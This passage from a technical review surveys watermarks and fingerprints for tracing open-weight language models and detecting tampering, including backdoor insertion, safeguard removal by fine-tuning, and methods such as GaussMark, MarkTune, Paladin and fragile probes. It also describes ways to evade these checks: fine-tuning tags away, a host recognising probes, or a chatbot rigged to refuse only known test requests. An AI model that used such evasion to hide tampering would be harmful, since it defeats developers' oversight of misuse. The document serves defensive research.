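3. The software picks the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

The green list changes with the context, so no word is always favoured and a reader has nothing obvious to notice. Someone with the key can reconstruct the list at each position and count the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens and *g* of them are green, the test statistic is

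*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. Take a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25. Chance would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the text has 80, then

*z* = (80 − 50) / 6.12 ≈ 4.9,

which unmarked text would reach only about once in two million times, by the usual normal approximation. In practice, the test counts a repeated phrase only once. The same words in the same context always have the same colour, so repetition would make weak evidence look strong.

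The strength of the signal depends on δ and on how many continuations are plausible. Where green tokens would normally have 25% of the probability, δ = 1 raises their share to 48%, δ = 2 to 71% and δ = 4 to 95%. Where only one continuation makes sense, as in the middle of a famous quotation, even a large δ changes little. The watermark is therefore stronger in creative writing than in short factual answers.

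This version doesn't work for open-weight models, because the bias is in the software that picks the tokens, and anyone running the model can leave that software out. The developer has to train the bias into the weights. Gu and colleagues (2024) did this by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Their student model imitated the original running with the green-list software, and learned to produce the biased probabilities without it.

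Gloaguen and colleagues confined the mark to one kind of text, for which they chose French. They start with two copies of the model, freeze one as the teacher and train the other on two goals. On French text, the student should match the teacher's probabilities with the green-list bias added, and on all other text it should match the teacher's ordinary probabilities. The training minimises

*L*<sub>watermark</sub>(French text) + λ *L*<sub>reg</sub>(other text),

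where λ sets the relative importance of the second goal. *L*<sub>watermark</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and *L*<sub>reg</sub> adds up the amounts by which the student gives any token more probability than the teacher does.

To test a service, the developer asks it 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the answers and computes *z*. The service can't easily block such questions without turning away French speakers. Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and ran the test five times on each. It detected the watermark every time and never flagged the unmarked originals. Average scores on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding fell by at most one percentage point.

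The best reason to expect this kind of watermark to survive fine-tuning is that the developer can ask the model more questions. Suppose that later training has weakened the bias until 27% of the tokens are green, compared with the 25% expected in unmarked text. A single answer of 200 tokens would give *z* = 0.65, which is indistinguishable from chance. But *z* grows with the square root of the amount of text, so fewer than 40 such answers, or 7,500 tokens, would give *z* = 4. Unmarked text exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, so a developer who tested 10,000 unrelated chatbots at that threshold would expect less than one false alarm. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin therefore has to remove nearly all of the bias.

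The damage to French text is greater than Gloaguen and colleagues reported. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with the original setting of δ = 4 and asked the model to write stories in French. The perplexity of the stories rose from 4.63 to 28.27. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a separate model would have to choose between to predict each token of the text, so a higher figure indicates worse writing. GPT-5 graded the stories from 1 to 10, giving the original model an average of 7.76 and the marked model 3.73. The score on the French benchmark had fallen only from 64% to 61%, because the benchmark consists of tasks such as multiple-choice questions. Hwang and colleagues also found that the figure Gloaguen's team had published as perplexity was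 the average uncertainty in the model's own predictions.

Lowering δ did not solve the problem. At δ = 2 perplexity was still more than double the original, and at δ = 1 the test failed to detect the watermark under the most damaging alteration tried. Hwang and colleagues therefore changed which tokens get the boost. The usual green list also promotes tokens that the model scores poorly, which makes the text worse. Their version boosts a green token only if its score is close to that of the top-scoring token, so the watermark mostly affects choices between tokens that were nearly tied. With δ still at 4, this raised perplexity by only 2% to 4% in two of their best settings. When they gave the same total boost to randomly chosen green tokens, perplexity rose by 11% to 25%.

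The sparser mark takes more text to detect. At 256 tokens, the two most restrictive settings fell below the detection threshold, and they passed it only after the developer had pooled many answers. Pooling works for identifying a chatbot that will answer a thousand questions, but not for deciding where a single email came from.

### Noise in the weights

The green-list method decides in advance how the text should change. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, make a small random change to the weights instead and let the text change as it will. Let θ stand for the weights in one matrix of one layer. The developer draws a random number for each of these weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The list of random numbers, ξ, is the secret key, and the developer publishes the model with weights

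θ + ξ.

The published model needs no extra training or special software, and it runs at the same speed as before.

Detection uses the gradient of the text's log-likelihood. For a text *y*, the original model can calculate log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*), the logarithm of the probability that it would have written *y*. The gradient, ∇ log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*), contains one number per weight and shows how much a small increase in that weight would raise the log-likelihood. If the published model wrote the text, the text should be a little more probable under the published weights than under the original ones, so the gradient should tend to point in the same direction as ξ. The statistic measures this agreement:

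ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*)⟩ / (σ ‖∇ log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*)‖).

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The double bars stand for the length of the gradient, and dividing by it puts all texts on the same scale.

The test works by adding up very small contributions from many weights. Block and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose "text" is a list of numbers, each equal to one of the weights plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If there are 10,000 weights and σ is 0.05, the change in any single number is too small to notice, but the 10,000 slight agreements between text and key add up to a ψ of about 5.

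For text unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, whether a person or another model wrote the text. This is because the key is a random list of independent normal numbers, which has the same distribution in every direction, so its agreement with any fixed gradient is also normally distributed. A developer who will accept a 1% false alarm rate can therefore set the threshold at 2.33 without calibrating it on a sample of innocent text. That rate is an average over all the keys the developer might have drawn, so the rate for a particular key could be somewhat higher or lower on a particular kind of text.

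The developer needs the suspect text, the key and the original weights to run the test. Block and colleagues call this white-box access, but the weights are the developer's own, so the test works even if the suspect model is available only through a website. The prompt that produced the text is useful but not essential. The test takes under a second for 1,000 tokens. It assumes that the developer has never released the original weights, since the key is the difference between those and the published ones. A company that has already published an unmarked version of a model therefore can't protect it by publishing a marked one.

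Block and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-Mini and found almost no loss of quality. The largest drop was in Llama's grade-school mathematics score, from 63.0% to 61.1%, which is within the margin of error. When a judge compared answers from the marked and unmarked versions of Llama, it preferred the marked version's 45% of the time, just below the range of 46% to 54% from comparing the unmarked model with itself. The watermark was hardest to detect in Phi-3.5-Mini, because its training as an assistant has made its answers more predictable, which leaves less room for a mark. This is a drawback here, because models with safeguards have usually had that kind of training.

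### Strengthening the noise by training

In GaussMark, more noise makes the mark easier to detect but the text worse. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) shows that the expected change in the model's output, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most a constant times σ²*d*, where *d* is the number of weights that receive noise. The watermark's signal also grows with σ and *d*.

MarkTune starts with a weaker dose of noise and then trains the model to amplify it. The model writes passages, the developer computes ψ for each one, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely. Left to itself, this would produce text that pleases the detector and nobody else, so the training also rewards the model for predicting human writing well. It maximises

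average ψ − λ × (prediction loss on human text).

Zhao and colleagues found that the more common safeguard, penalising any departure from the original model, did no better than GaussMark, because a stronger mark necessarily moves the model away from the original. Text can differ from the original model's and still be good, so training can instead look for changes that strengthen the mark without making the text worse. In a simplified mathematical model, a small step of size κ in the best direction raises the signal in proportion to κ but reduces quality only in proportion to κ². A step a tenth as large would therefore give a tenth of the signal with a hundredth of the quality loss.

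The table gives the results for single 200-token texts at a 1% false alarm rate. The percentage is the detection rate, and the number after it is perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model and task | No mark | Distilled green list | GaussMark | MarkTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, news | 4.92 | 76%, 5.54 | 79%, 5.16 | 96%, 5.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, long answers | 2.67 | 54%, 3.09 | 73%, 2.83 | 94%, 2.78 |
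| Llama-2-7B, news | 6.55 | 58%, 7.04 | 71%, 6.78 | 98%, 6.75 |
| Llama-2-7B, long answers | 7.86 | 75%, 8.53 | 62%, 8.13 | 93%, 8.19 |

MarkTune detects far more texts than GaussMark in every row, at about the same perplexity. The distilled green list here uses a mild bias, δ = 1, which the team chose to protect quality. A stronger bias would detect more texts but reduce their quality more. The extra training took about 8 hours for Qwen and 13.5 hours for Llama on four high-end graphics processors, which is negligible for a company that can train a language model from scratch.

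A false alarm rate of 1% is too high for scanning the internet, where most text has no connection with the developer's model. It matters less when testing a suspect chatbot, because the developer can combine many answers into one long text and set a much stricter threshold. Zhao and colleagues also tested marked text against the wrong keys and found that false alarms stayed close to the intended rate. A developer could therefore use a different key for each version of a model and trace a derivative to its version, much as Spitzner suggested putting a different login in each executive's mailbox.

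One gap in the case for robust watermarks is that the main quality tests in these studies did not check whether a marked model still refuses harmful requests, only its knowledge, mathematics, coding and fluency. Both models in the MarkTune experiments were base models, which have had no refusal training. Distillation and MarkTune are forms of fine-tuning, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The developer could plant the mark before the safety training or repeat some of that training afterwards, but would then have to check that the mark was still there.

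### Identifying a model and identifying its text

Xu and colleagues divide the misuse of open-weight models into two cases that call for different tests. In the first, a company breaks the licence, for instance by selling access to a model that is free only for non-commercial use, or by presenting someone else's model as its own. The developer wants to know whether a service runs on the model, and can send that service as many questions as necessary. In the second, someone uses the model to write harmful material and spreads it online. The developer has only the text and didn't choose the prompt that produced it.

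Trigger fingerprints work only in the first case. A fraudulent email does not contain the answer to a secret question, because nobody asked the model that question when it wrote the email. A distilled green list can work in both cases, because it biases everything the model writes, or at least everything it writes on the chosen subject. But the evidence from a single text is much weaker. Xu and colleagues reported p-values below 10<sup>−500</sup> when they pooled many answers from an unaltered model, but between about 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−12</sup> for individual texts. The single-text results are still very strong, but fine-tuning would not have to weaken the mark as much to make it undetectable, and the team found that distilled marks faded more easily than trigger fingerprints.

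A positive result in the second case shows which model probably wrote the text, but not whether anyone removed the model's safeguards. Someone else has to judge whether the text is harmful, and even an unaltered model sometimes produces harmful text in response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals. The three-step procedure at the start of this section therefore applies only to Xu's first case, in which the developer can question the suspect model directly. If the user runs the model on a private computer and only the output becomes public, the developer can't do the refusal test.

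### A tag that appears on misuse

All the marks so far are present whether or not the user is honest. A honeytoken gives a signal only when someone does something they should not. The closest equivalent for language models is in *Paladin*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. Pang, Meng and colleagues train a model to leave a hidden tag in its text when it writes a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving away passwords or money. Other text should carry no tag.

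Pang and colleagues are concerned with criminals who take an open-weight model, make it more compliant by fine-tuning or with a built-in jailbreak prompt, and sell access to it. The researchers want the developer to plant the tag before release, so that emails from these services can be identified. In the simplest version, the trigger is the phrase "phishing email" in the user's request, and the tag is a zero-width space, an invisible character, after the word "Dear" or "Subject". A mail filter can check for this character in a fraction of a second, without running a language model.

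The team tried three ways of training the tag into Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5:

- Paladin-base shows the model examples of tagged phishing emails and untagged normal text.
- Paladin-core shows it pairs of answers, one with a tag and one without, and trains it to prefer the right one.
- Paladin-pro has it write 12 answers to each request and rewards the ones that use the tag correctly.

When requests contained the phrase "phishing email", Paladin-base tagged nearly all the phishing emails and almost none of the normal ones. But a criminal can easily ask for a message from a bank that persuades the reader to click a link, without mentioning phishing. On such requests, Paladin-base's detection rate fell to between 0.4% and 14%, because the model had learned to react to the phrase rather than to what the user wanted. Paladin-pro's detection rate was between 29% and 55%.

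Paladin-core detected more of the disguised requests on Llama 3, at 82% to 99%, but probably because it was adding the tag to almost everything. In Pang and colleagues' earlier results on the same model, it correctly left fewer than 20% of normal emails untagged. They suggest instead that learning from preferences gave the model a better grasp of meaning. On Qwen 2.5, Paladin-core detected only 35% to 43% of the disguised requests.

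The team also trained Llama 2 with the disguised requests as triggers, and tried a subtler tag that replaces the invisible character with a shift in word choice where the model has several reasonable options. The defender detects this tag by comparing how probable the text is under the tagged model and under the original.

| Training on Llama 2 | Detection rate on disguised requests | Time to check the test emails |
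|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests, invisible character | 48–52% | Under 1 second |
| The phrase "phishing email", shift in word choice | 71–77% | 4 to 6 minutes |
| Disguised requests, shift in word choice | 75–85% | 2.5 to 4.5 minutes |

The subtler tag is more reliable, but it can't be found with a quick search for one character. Asking a language model whether each email was phishing, without using a tag, caught 81% of the disguised requests on the same model and took about five minutes. Pang and colleagues themselves conclude that the word-choice tag is impractical on a large scale.

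The tags held up fairly well against jailbreak prompts, with detection rates of 82% to 100%. After fine-tuning on 250 untagged phishing emails with a small LoRA adapter, the detection rate for the simplest version of the invisible character fell by more than 30 percentage points, while the other combinations changed little. The experiments also give little evidence about false alarms in a real mail system. Pang and colleagues measured how often their models put a tag in harmless emails, but a filter would mostly process emails from people and other models, some of which may contain invisible characters for innocent reasons.

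Of the schemes here, Paladin comes closest to an alarm for safeguard removal, though its formal description starts with an uncensored model that writes phishing emails on request. If a developer instead trained the tag into a model that normally refuses such requests, the tag would appear only after someone had overcome the refusals, so each tagged email would be evidence that this had happened. The tag would not distinguish a jailbreak from a change to the weights, and it would cover only the kind of misuse it was trained on. It would also be hard to train a model both to refuse a request and to tag the answer it is supposed never to give. More fundamentally, Pang and colleagues say that a criminal vendor who knows about the tag can easily remove it by fine-tuning, a limitation they say applies to all existing defences.

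## The case for a watermark that breaks when the model is changed

Fine-tuning can erase Paladin's tag, which is a weakness only because the tag has to be present to be useful. A fragile watermark instead reveals changes to the model by breaking, like the seal on a medicine bottle, so its designers want it to be as sensitive as possible.

The idea comes from cloud computing. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who trains a model and uploads it to a cloud company's servers, where the customer can no longer inspect the file or compute its checksum. If someone alters the hosted copy, for instance by planting a backdoor that makes it misread certain traffic signs, it may still answer ordinary queries correctly. The paper proposes checking the model with a few inputs whose answers are unusually sensitive to the weights, and reports detecting alterations with over 99% accuracy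 using fewer than ten queries.

### How a probe reacts

In most of these schemes, the owner searches for sensitive inputs, or probes, records the intact model's answers, and later runs the same probes on the hosted copy. A different answer suggests that someone has changed the model. The owner plants nothing in the model, so "watermark" is a loose term, and many researchers prefer "fingerprint". The model performs exactly as before, and a developer can choose probes even for a model that is already public. GaussMark can't be added to a public model, because it depends on keeping the unmarked weights secret.

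Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024), in *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, describe two ways to find probes. One uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If *f*(*W*, *x*) is the output of a model with weights *W* for the input *x*, a small change Δ*w* in the weights changes the output to about

*f*(*W* + Δ*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*W*, *x*) + (∂*f*/∂*W*) · Δ*w*.

The owner cannot control Δ*w*, which depends on whoever alters the model, but can choose the input *x*. A computer search adjusts *x* step by step to make the gradient ∂*f*/∂*W* larger, so that even a small Δ*w* has a visible effect.

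The other way uses the model's decision boundaries. An image classifier gives each category a probability and chooses the highest. For a clear photograph of a dog, "dog" may get 99%, and a slight change in the weights will not alter the answer. If "dog" and "cat" are almost equal, the same change can switch the answer. In *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023) observed that models repeatedly learn and forget some training images, and that the probabilities for these images are unusually even. They adjust ordinary images until the probabilities even out, with little visible effect.

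Suppose an alteration flips the answer to each probe with probability 0.5. If the probes react independently, the chance that ten of them all miss it is

0.5<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024.

The arithmetic is the same as for the fake loan applications, and even weak probes are effective in numbers. If each probe has a 0.2 probability of reacting to an alteration, twenty independent probes will all miss it about 1% of the time. But if the probes all lie near the same boundary, they will all miss an alteration that leaves that boundary unchanged.

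### Tests on image classifiers

Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, trained a second network to generate 100 probes for ResNet-18, an image classifier with ten categories. For one of these probes, the classifier's top category had a probability of 24.5% and five others had about 15% each. They then fine-tuned the classifier on data containing a backdoor for 60 epochs (passes through the data). The share of probes for which the classifier still gave the recorded answer fell sharply within the first epoch.

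The scheme also worked on larger classifiers, up to ResNet-152, when the team changed only the last layer. At a typical setting, the answers to between 31% and 43% of the probes stayed the same on average. With 100 categories instead of ten, that average rose to 68%, but the answers to at least three of the 100 probes changed in every epoch, and one changed answer is enough to raise an alarm. The scheme failed when the team gave sensitivity very little weight in generating the probes. No answers changed in any epoch, so the owner would have missed the alteration.

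A decision boundary can move in either direction, and a probe on one side detects movement in only one direction. Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, therefore used pairs of probes, with one just on each side of the boundary. They planted backdoors in three image classifiers and tested each with 150 pairs. The backdoors changed the model's output for between 92.6% and 99.6% of the pairs, compared with between 0% and 3.2% of ordinary images. A customer who checked the model with ordinary images would therefore have had little chance of noticing the backdoor.

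### Tests on language models

Most work on fragile watermarking was still about image classifiers when the 2024 survey appeared. Language models are harder to check because they normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so an unaltered model can give different answers to the same question.

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by recording the 50 most likely first tokens of the answer to each probe. If a later answer begins with any other token, the test counts the model as altered. The team tried this on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on harmless data, planting backdoors in them or quantising them. A single probe detected between 43% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the model and the alteration, and five probes detected at least 99.2%. Five independent probes that each detect 43% would together detect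 about 94%. The team's five probes probably did better because they were chosen so that the model represents them very differently from each other.

In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, look for prompts that the model answers with near certainty, but where a small change in the weights would upset that certainty. They repeat each prompt up to 100 times and test whether the mix of answers has changed in a way that a different temperature can't explain. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, and hosts often change it for ordinary reasons. After only ten steps of fine-tuning on poisoned data, one prompt detected the change 38% of the time and five prompts 98.8%. When the team adapted two image schemes to the same small language model, including the one by He and colleagues, a single prompt detected only 11% to 15% of fully trained poisoned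 versions, while the new method detected 42% to 89%.

Hu and colleagues report false alarm rates of at most 1.5% at normal settings. Bai and colleagues had no false alarms unless the host made the model's choices more random than they had allowed for. The rate was then 11.2% with one probe and 2.8% with five. This is odd because their rule raises an alarm if any probe reacts, so using more probes should produce more false alarms. The false alarm rates need confirming before anyone relies on them.

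Both methods need access to the original weights to find probes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without it by using prompts for which two possible first tokens are tied. The software divides each token's score by the temperature *T* before converting the scores into probabilities, so the odds between two tokens with scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ are

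*e*<sup>(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*</sup>.

If the scores are equal, the odds are even at any temperature. If fine-tuning then raises one score by 0.01, the odds at *T* = 1 become 1.01 to 1, which would take many thousands of queries to detect. At *T* = 0.001 they become about 22,000 to 1, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers almost always produces the same one. A prompt without a tie doesn't work, because if one token was already well ahead, the model always chose it at low temperature and still does.

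Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but they are common in practice, partly because computers round the scores. The team finds them by sending random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping the prompts that get more than one answer.

Chauvin and colleagues used five such prompts to test nine open-weight models after a single step of fine-tuning. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.87, meaning the test scored a randomly chosen altered model higher than an unaltered one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

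### What a broken seal means when the weights are public

A cloud customer who expects the hosted model to stay the same can treat any change as suspicious, but the developer of an open-weight model expects people to change it, and the licence often allows it. The table shows how often a single probe in Bai and colleagues' tests reacted to three kinds of change. Both kinds of fine-tuning used LoRA.

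| Model | Harmless fine-tuning | Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor | 8-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 69% | 75% | 63% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 56% | 80% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 87% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 63% | 50% |

The probes react somewhat more often to backdoors on three of the models, but with five probes every figure is above 99%, so the differences practically disappear. Bai's team did not test safeguard removal, but probes this sensitive would very probably react to it too. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 derivatives have lost their safeguards. The seal would break on nearly all 10,000, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine, which is no better than the developer would do by picking derivatives at random.

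Probes are also unnecessary if the developer can obtain the altered file. A checksum, or hash, reveals any change, and subtracting one set of weights from the other shows exactly where the changes are. Some fragile marks hide a hash inside the weights so that the owner can locate the altered parts, and a few can help repair them, according to the survey by Gao and colleagues. These features are of little use when anyone can download the original.

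That leaves models served through a website, whose weights outsiders cannot hash. A seal on these models may also break for innocent reasons. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that honest hosts serve the same language model in many legitimate ways, and a useful test has to tolerate all of them. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the Llama services examined deviated from the reference weights. If that is typical, a very sensitive seal would often break even among hosts who claim to offer the original model.

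An intact watermark is more informative than a broken one. If a host advertises the original gpt-oss and all the probes get their recorded answers, the weights are probably as OpenAI released them, with the refusal training intact. A customer could use this to choose a host, and a developer looking for copies with the refusal training removed could use it to rule out unaltered ones. This works only if the host can't recognise the probes. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) found with image classifiers that the probes' sensitivity to model changes helps a host who knows the scheme to pick them out.

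### A robust mark and a fragile mark together

A broken fragile watermark doesn't show that the model came from the developer. When Bai and colleagues replaced one language model with another, five probes flagged at least 99.8% of the replacements, just as they flagged alterations. Adding a robust watermark removes this ambiguity. If both marks are present, the model is an unaltered copy. If only the robust mark is present, the model is the developer's and someone has altered it. If both are gone, it is probably someone else's model, or a derivative altered heavily enough to remove the robust mark.

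*Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that fragile and robust watermarks can respond differently to the same change. The team trained seven image-processing models to return a solid green image whenever the input had a small purple square in one corner. Before any alteration, the output's similarity to the green image was about 1, an almost perfect match. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the similarity was close to zero in most cases and never higher than 0.55. Two robust watermarks stayed at about 1 under the same tests.

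This comparison has two weaknesses. In one of the two robust schemes, a separate network adds the mark after the model has produced its picture, so fine-tuning the model could hardly have affected the mark. The team also put the robust and fragile marks in different copies of the model, so it is unclear whether both would work in a single set of weights or interfere with each other.

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a robust watermark with a fragile one, but in generated text rather than in the model's weights. Every generated token carries both signals, with separate keys, and the detector sorts passages into intact, tampered with and unmarked. The method detects edits to the model's output, which can happen without any change to the model. It also shows that one detector can read both kinds of signal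 and distinguish three cases, as a pair of marks in the weights would require.

Even a perfect pair of robust and fragile marks would only establish that a model is "ours, and altered", which is true of every legitimate derivative. The robust mark and the refusal test can already identify derivatives that have lost their safeguards, without a fragile mark. The fragile mark might help explain a failed refusal test. If a chatbot complies with harmful requests, the host may be using a jailbreak if the fragile mark is intact, or someone may have changed the weights if it is broken. But Chauvin and colleagues include new system prompts among the changes that a test like the fragile mark can detect, so a jailbreak in the system prompt could break the mark as well.

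### A seal that breaks only when refusals go

The most useful fragile mark would survive ordinary fine-tuning and break when a model lost its refusals. None of the studies of fragile marks and probes discussed above reports one. The closest is a "semi-fragile" mark for image classifiers by Yuan and colleagues, described in the 2024 survey. It tolerates pruning (setting unimportant weights to zero) and quantisation but reacts to backdoors. Its probes are a compromise between images near a decision boundary, whose classification changes after almost any modification to the model, and natural images, whose classification rarely changes. The survey notes that the right balance is hard to find for different situations.

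Distinguishing compression from a backdoor is also easier than distinguishing two kinds of fine-tuning. A hospital that trains a model on clinical notes may change the weights more than someone who removes refusals with a short LoRA run or a direct edit, so the watermark can't rely on the size of the change. It would have to depend on the same parts of the model as refusal, so that removing one damages the other, whatever the method.

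MiSentry, an image scheme that Hoque and colleagues describe, might be one starting point. It chooses probes by looking for inputs on which the original model and a collection of altered versions give different outputs. A developer could make two collections, one of derivatives without safeguards and one of harmless derivatives, and look for probes that react only to the first. The obvious risk is that such probes would miss removal methods that were not used in the collection.

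To succeed, the mark would have to stay intact on nearly all models that had not been stripped, because stripped models are a small minority. A mark that followed refusal behaviour would also break in some cases where harmless fine-tuning had accidentally weakened the refusals.

A hidden mark would also have to improve on the refusal test, which a host could defeat by programming a chatbot to refuse well-known test requests while answering similar ones from its customers. A mark checked with harmless questions might avoid this problem. The developer would also not have to collect dangerous answers to grade them.

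## The case for comparing models without planting a mark

Some researchers think that a developer can recognise a derivative, as well as detect a change, from traces that ordinary training leaves in a model, without planting anything in it. If they are right, developers could avoid the drawbacks of marking, such as the damage to French text that Hwang and colleagues measured, and could trace unmarked models they released long ago.

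To replace the watermark entirely, a comparison would have to establish whether a suspect model descends from the developer's and what someone has changed in it. The evidence that comparisons can establish descent is much stronger than the evidence that they can identify changes, partly because two of the descent tests have exact false alarm rates.

### Traces of the random start

Developers give a model random weights before training it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counts two models as independent if they started from separately drawn random weights, and tests for a shared start by comparing the finished models.

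It relies on the hidden units, which are the intermediate calculations inside a layer. A layer has thousands of them, and their order is arbitrary. Random starting weights make every order equally likely, and ordinary training treats every position alike. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them where they were. Unit 5 of a derivative therefore still resembles unit 5 of the original, whereas the closest match in an unrelated model could be anywhere. The test works as follows:

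1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. This is 1 if two lists have the same order and close to 0 if their orders are unrelated.
4. Convert ρ to a p-value and combine the p-values from all the layers.

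For two unrelated models, the pairing in step 2 is a random shuffle. The distribution of ρ for random shuffles is known, so the developer can set the false alarm rate without calibrating the test on unrelated models.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 210 pairs drawn from 21 models with the Llama-7B design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, often with p-values too small for a computer's standard number format. One of the derivatives, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself had trained on. The team also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2. The test correctly classified as unrelated two models that the team trained on the same data from different random starts.

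The exact p-values are valid only if nobody has deliberately disguised the derivative. Zhu and colleagues offer another version of the test for cases where someone may have. It compares two kinds of internal signal that a disguise should affect in the same way. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as true p-values would be. On related pairs, the result stayed close to zero even after the team retrained individual layers from scratch. The test also works on models of different sizes, and the team used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had reused in Llama 3.2-3B.

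Both versions require the two models' weights, so they can't test a chatbot on a website. They also treat a model as independent if someone trained it from scratch to imitate another, although such a model counts as a derivative under Google's terms for the earlier Gemma models.

### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look for traces in a model's predictions instead. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which the older writing is still faintly visible. Similarly, a language model's training text leaves traces in its predictions, and text seen late in training leaves slightly stronger traces than text seen early. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random and unique to one training run.

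The developer chooses many snippets of training text at random and looks up the training step *t*<sub>*i*</sub> at which the model saw each snippet *x*<sub>*i*</sub>. The suspect model gives each snippet a probability *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>). Some text is simply easier to predict, so the developer corrects for this with *p*₀(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), the probability under an unrelated reference model. The test statistic is

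φ = ρ( log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − log *p*₀(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ).

If the suspect descends from the developer's model, later snippets should be a little more probable and φ should be positive.

The shuffling makes the p-value exact. If the suspect model has nothing to do with the developer's training run, it contains no information about the order the shuffle produced, and that order is only one of many that were equally likely. The developer could reshuffle the step numbers 999 times, calculate φ each time and see where the real value ranks among the 1,000 values. For an unrelated model every rank is equally likely, so the real value has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the highest.

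This is true whatever the training data contains. An unrelated model may have trained on the same web pages, which would make all of them easier for it to predict, but the pages that came late in someone else's training run should not be easier than the rest. In practice the team used the known distribution of ρ instead of reshuffling, which allows much smaller p-values.

The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 for unaltered models, so the test needs a lot of text. With φ = 0.02 and 1,000 snippets, the p-value is about 0.26, too high to count as evidence. With 100,000 snippets, the same correlation gives a p-value of about 10<sup>−10</sup>.

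Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with public training data. The original models had 1 to 12 billion parameters. The paper's summary reports p-values of about 10<sup>−8</sup> or lower in all but six cases, but the detailed tables contain seven exceptions. Four of these were still convincing, with p-values of 1.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> or lower. The other three were misses, with p-values from 0.03 to 0.64.

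All three misses were fine-tunes of a small Pythia model (1.4 billion parameters) and had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their perplexity on the original training data had risen from about 20 to between 90 and 270. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these models escaped detection only with a considerable loss of quality. That is probably right for a general chatbot, though such a model might still do the narrow job its maker wanted. None of the six unrelated models they checked had a p-value below 0.1.

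The test also exposed an error in the documentation for one version of Pythia, which listed a dataset with the duplicates removed as the training data. The test found no sign of that dataset's order, but detected the order of the original dataset with a p-value of about 10<sup>−60</sup>.

The developer needs only the suspect's token probabilities, not its weights, and can estimate those probabilities from its answers. The team took three million snippets from OLMo-7B's training data, asked for one continuation of each and got a p-value of 0.00016. A company could do this, but a host might well notice three million requests to continue fragments of web pages.

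### The argument against planted canaries

Kuditipudi and colleagues want a test to be effective, transparent (it still works when the details of the model and its training are public) and noninvasive (the developer doesn't have to alter the model or its training data). A planted canary, such as a random string that the model has memorised, can be effective, but the developer has to alter the model to plant it. Another method is to hold back some text and check whether a suspect model does worse on it than on the training data. This fails once the text is public, because the suspect model's developer can train on it.

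Nobody can add a mark to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but a developer who kept the training records can still test for descendants of those copies. Lost quality is a weaker objection to marks in general, since GaussMark and MarkTune did little measurable harm.

An outsider can check the result only if the developer discloses the training data and its order, and many developers keep their data private for fear of copyright claims or competitors. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A developer can also run the test privately, but others would then have to trust the result.

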